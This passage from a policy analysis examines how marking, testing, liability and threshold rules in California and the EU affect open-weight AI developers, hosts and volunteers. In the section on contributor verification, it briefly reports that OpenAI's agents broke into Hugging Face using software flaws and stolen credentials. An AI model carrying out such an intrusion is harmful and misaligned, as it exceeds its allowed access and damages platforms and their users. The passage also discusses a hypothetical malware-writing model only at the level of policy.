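She would probably comply even though a downloader can switch that program off. The CalMatters text requires the mark in a picture to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, but doesn't apply that test to the model's ability to add marks. It also includes a procedure for licensees who disable marking, which would make little sense if the developer were already in breach because licensees could do so. A court could still take a stricter view of a developer who publishes weights with no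 marking, now that built-in marks exist. Such cases will depend on the meaning of "technically feasible", and the Act doesn't explain how much effort or loss of quality that requires.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that people can remove watermarks fairly easily with screenshots, file compression or image editors. They can also pass a real photograph through an AI system to get a copy that looks the same but carries an AI mark. Someone caught in an embarrassing photograph could use such a copy to claim that the original was fake.

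### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and it covers text as well as images, video and audio. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to Article 50.

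The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules described those rules as aligned with California's law in a press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The EU AI Act and California's law require similar marks but divide the duties differently. Article 50 of the EU Act applies to the provider of a system and, for deepfakes and some published text, to anyone who uses it professionally. It has no equivalent of California's ban on hosting models that don't mark their output.

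Article 50 also applies to systems rather than bare models. If Pellworth sells drafting software in Europe, it has to mark the text that the software generates, whether or not Calder Labs built anything into Calder-1. The hobbyist may have no duty, because the AI Act covers systems that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and a hobby usually isn't one. California's law could therefore require her to provide a marking system for users there, even if the AI Act doesn't require one for users in Lisbon, where she lives.

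The voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how providers can comply. No single technique is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, so the code recommends combining several, such as signed records and watermarks. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports that signatories must keep the marks on any material that users feed into their systems. They must also forbid users from deliberately removing marks. The European Commission and the board of national regulators have assessed the code as adequate, so companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply.

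The first draft of the code suggested that open-weight developers encode marks in the weights during training, to help the businesses that later build on their models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. That would have suited companies like Pellworth, which can't easily add a built-in mark to somebody else's model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) finds that the final code is less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects. According to GitHub, the code accepts that open-source developers do enough if their documentation tells downstream users about good practice.

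Documentation is cheap and compatible with every licence, but it lets whoever runs the model decide whether to mark its output. Built-in marks would protect more people by default. California's Act does not distinguish between companies that train large image models and those who modify them. A reasonable compromise would be to expect built-in marks from the companies, which can spread the cost over millions of users, and to ask modifiers only not to remove the marks deliberately.

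Few image services marked their output properly before these laws took effect. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% and visible labels suitable for deepfakes in only 18%. Regulators can find and fine these services, so proper marking should have become more common since August 2026. Neither law has much influence over images that people make at home with downloaded models, which the study did not measure, so for now a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real.

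## What do these rules cost open-source projects?

The hobbyist who published Azulejo earns nothing from it and has no legal department, but California's statute imposes the same marking duties on her as on a company with millions of users.

Many safety duties burden small projects more because they cost about the same regardless of project size. Suppose a law required every new or modified model to undergo 1,000 chip-hours of hostile fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $2,000. The table compares this with what each project spends on training. The figures are rough estimates that assume a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and leave out salaries, data and failed runs.

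| Project | Operations | Computing cost | Cost of the test by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer fine-tunes the small Calder-1 on 10 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $1.70 | 1,200 times as much |
| Pellworth fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | $83 | 24 times as much |
| A university group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | $58,000 | 3.4% |
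| Calder Labs trains the small Calder-1 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | $2.5 million | 0.08% |
| Calder Labs trains the large Calder-1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 0.004% |

Few volunteers would pay $2,000 to give away something that cost them less than $2 to make. The rest would stop publishing or publish anonymously.

The university group could easily afford the computing needed to filter its training data, but the biology texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000, over three times the group's entire computing bill. A government could pay for such material once and lend it to approved testers.

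Paperwork costs open-source projects less money. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* explains that most duties for open developers involve documentation, disclosure and existing copyright and privacy rules, and that many projects already follow these practices. Meeting these duties would mainly take volunteers' time.

A start-up such as Pellworth has to test again whenever it changes the model, and a filter can add 40% to a small model's computing needs. Such start-ups also depend on other companies continuing to publish weights. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that in July 2026 the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, describing access to foreign open-weight models as a matter of commercial survival for companies that need something cheaper than the leading APIs. A ban on Chinese models would probably cost these companies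 far more than a testing duty.

A small host has to screen other people's work, so its costs grow with the number of uploads even if its income doesn't. Civitai blocked British visitors rather than comply with the UK's requirements. Large developers spend the most on safety frameworks, auditors and outside tests, but they can spread the cost over many customers.

### Will open platforms admit only verified contributors?

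Hosts also have to defend against attacks. At least nine AI development platforms reported break-ins in October 2026, according to the security company Wiz, cited by the French technology site Clubic. Hackers took API keys from the programming tool OpenCode, and some developers then received bills for requests they had not made. At Fireworks, which runs and trains open models for customers, the hackers also viewed some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights.

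Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. Platforms could let only verified members publish models, or check developers' profiles before letting them use certain functions. Hugging Face is trying to avoid this by monitoring its systems more closely and replacing administrators' access tokens more often, so that a stolen token soon stops working. Solaiman acknowledges that not every platform can pay for such monitoring.

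Verification would affect independent researchers differently depending on the check. Confirming a phone number takes a few minutes, but checking someone's employer or publications could exclude a student, a self-taught programmer or a researcher who uses a pseudonym for fear of their own government. It could also exclude people who publish modified models to show that a safeguard fails.

Checking who uploads models would have done little against the attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's agents got in by combining software flaws with stolen credentials, according to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*. GitHub's response to malicious code works better against stolen credentials. GitHub cancelled old access tokens, shortened the life of new ones and tightened the conditions for publishing on npm, its library of JavaScript software, but still lets anyone contribute.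 Identity checks are more useful against malicious uploads, and a host could limit the checks to accounts whose files many people download.

### Do restrictions concentrate power?

Besides costing money, restrictions may leave more of the world dependent on a few companies and countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China had about 15%.

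Most governments can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and laws. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to a foreign provider.

Falling prices only partly answer this concern. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a cheap API still leaves a country dependent on the company that runs it. The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 supports this point, because it would not have affected a ministry running a downloaded model.

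The paper offers weaker support for its other claim, that restrictions push people into places nobody monitors. It cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people evading bans, but the first concerns hardware and the second concerns public AI tools in general. Neither shows what would happen if a government restricted open-weight models.

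The supply of open-weight models is also concentrated. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. Alibaba's Qwen had 151,448 derivative models. A country that builds on Qwen can keep the version it has, but it depends on Alibaba, and perhaps on China's export officials, for the next one.

The concentration argument is therefore strongest against bans and broad licensing, and much weaker against a test that applies only to the most expensive models, because the companies that train those models are already few and rich.

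Supporters of early rules can also reply that a serious accident with an open-weight model would lead to harsher rules. A government could not recall the model, so it would be under pressure to restrict future releases and the platforms that host them. Civitai's ban on all depictions of real people shows how broad a rule can become when someone has to write it in a hurry. The time to prepare is also short. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

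This is a prediction about politics, and the Hugging Face break-in had the opposite effect, with uploads to the site rising by 58% in the following two weeks. But OpenAI's models carried out that attack, and the open-weight movement would find it much harder to benefit from an attack by an open-weight model.

Early rules can also become stricter. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, an early critic of the FRONTIER Act accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI but objected that a regulator could change its thresholds. thezvi answers that no law can both guarantee that anyone may always publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. That is right, but legislators could require a public consultation before a regulator lowers a threshold.

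### What gets under a threshold?

The simplest way to spare small projects is to apply a law only above a certain size. But if a volunteer trained the small model Calder-1 to write data-destroying malware on request, then published the result for free, the law might not cover it.

A threshold based on computation would miss this model, just as the EU's one-third test misses most dangerous modifications. Even the original small Calder-1 was trained with less than a fifth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

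A revenue threshold would also exempt the volunteer, who has no revenue. But it could also exempt a well-funded start-up that publishes a far more dangerous model before earning anything. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by counting spending on AI as well as revenue.

Counting users works for an online service but not for a downloaded model, because nobody knows how many people run each copy. A model also has no users on the day of its release, so a threshold of a million users would exempt it just when a regulator has the best chance of stopping it.

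None of these thresholds measures danger. A regulator could instead run a short automated test costing a few dollars, then reserve the 1,000-hour test for models that do well at dangerous tasks. The short test would miss some dangerous models, but it would cost most volunteers almost nothing. Bans on a particular harmful use, such as the EU's ban on nudification systems, need no size threshold.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

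The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network, and it classifies software projects by their role and whether they make money. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

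An individual who gives away open-source software has no duties under the Act. Commission guidance from July 2026 confirms that a donation link doesn't normally change this, even if donations exceed costs (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). People who contribute code without controlling a project's releases are also exempt, and a platform doesn't become a distributor merely by hosting the files.

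A "steward" is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. It can be a foundation or a company that offers a free version of its paid software. Stewards must document a security policy, encourage developers to handle flaws properly and cooperate with the authorities. They face no administrative fines, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The Act leaves most of the work to companies that put open-source components into commercial products. They must check each component, for example by looking at its record of security updates or running tests. If they find a flaw, they must tell whoever maintains the component and fix it, sharing the fix where appropriate. An AI law could similarly require Pellworth to test Calder-1 before selling a product built on it and to report any problems to Calder Labs.

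These exemptions fit open-weight models poorly. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Weights are probably not source code, so a developer that publishes only weights may not qualify. A developer whose licence bans certain uses would not qualify either. An industry coalition still counts steward status among its unresolved concerns, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

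The Act would not cover the malware-writing model because its maker is an individual who charges nothing for it. Even for a commercial seller, the Act would mainly regulate security flaws in the product itself, not what people use it to attack.

A steward category could still work for AI. It might require a university group to publish a contact for reports, explain what it tested and say when it would withdraw a file. These requirements would help users who want a safer version, but would not stop someone who prefers the dangerous version and has already saved it.

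### What the new liability rules leave out

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products, whether customers download them or use them online. Its no-fault liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament.

The exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects a volunteer who writes it, but not a company that puts it into a product for sale. The company is liable for defects in the software. A developer that gives software away can still lose the exemption if it demands personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

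Suppose someone uses the malware-writing model to wipe a family's computer. The directive covers destroyed private data, but the family could not use it against the volunteer. If a company had sold the model, the family would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused their loss. The directive protects only individuals and excludes data used for work, so a business that lost its records could not claim under it. Invasion of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so a woman whose face appears in a deepfake would need to show another kind of damage, such as a medically certified psychological injury.

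National laws on negligence and crime still apply to the volunteer despite the exemption, and publishing a model designed to write malware would be hard to present as an innocent mistake. But victims would have to find the volunteer before they could bring a claim.

### Rewarding safer releases

Governments could also pay for safety work or reward it in other ways. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would offer antitrust protection in exchange for regular, independently tested open releases.

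Developers want this protection because companies are unsure how far the law lets them cooperate. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems, and the obstacle may be even greater for start-ups. The institute's plan would let the leading developers work together against theft and rivals that train models on the answers their models give.

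Open-source projects would gain a dependable supply of tested models. American releases are now voluntary and irregular, which makes them hard to plan around. Their licences are also stricter than those of Chinese models. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, compared with 29% of American ones. The institute expects competition between API providers to push prices towards the cost of computing, which would help start-ups most.

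The plan's fixed schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model that is due for release, so a failed test would have to delay publication without immediately ending the developer's antitrust protection. Start-ups also cannot release leading models regularly enough to qualify for that protection. Without an easier way for small companies to qualify, the plan could strengthen the same few developers whose power worries supporters of open weights.

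*Position* (2025) proposes replacing the bargain with a requirement that leading developers publish small "analog" versions of their models after a delay, so that outsiders can do safety research on them. Limiting the size of these models reduces the danger but also makes them less useful to a start-up that needs to compete with Qwen.

R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends easing developers' fear of lawsuits with liability protection that varies with risk. It also recommends that government and industry work together to check models. Calder Labs might value the protection enough to pay for a thorough test. A volunteer who is unlikely to be sued has less to gain, and the maker of the malware model would not apply for it.

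Free testing would help volunteers and university groups more. A government couldn't offer it to everyone, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, and testing them all at $2,000 each would cost $4 billion in computing. Testing the 1,000 widely used models that show signs of dangerous ability would cost about $2 million, plus the evaluators' salaries.
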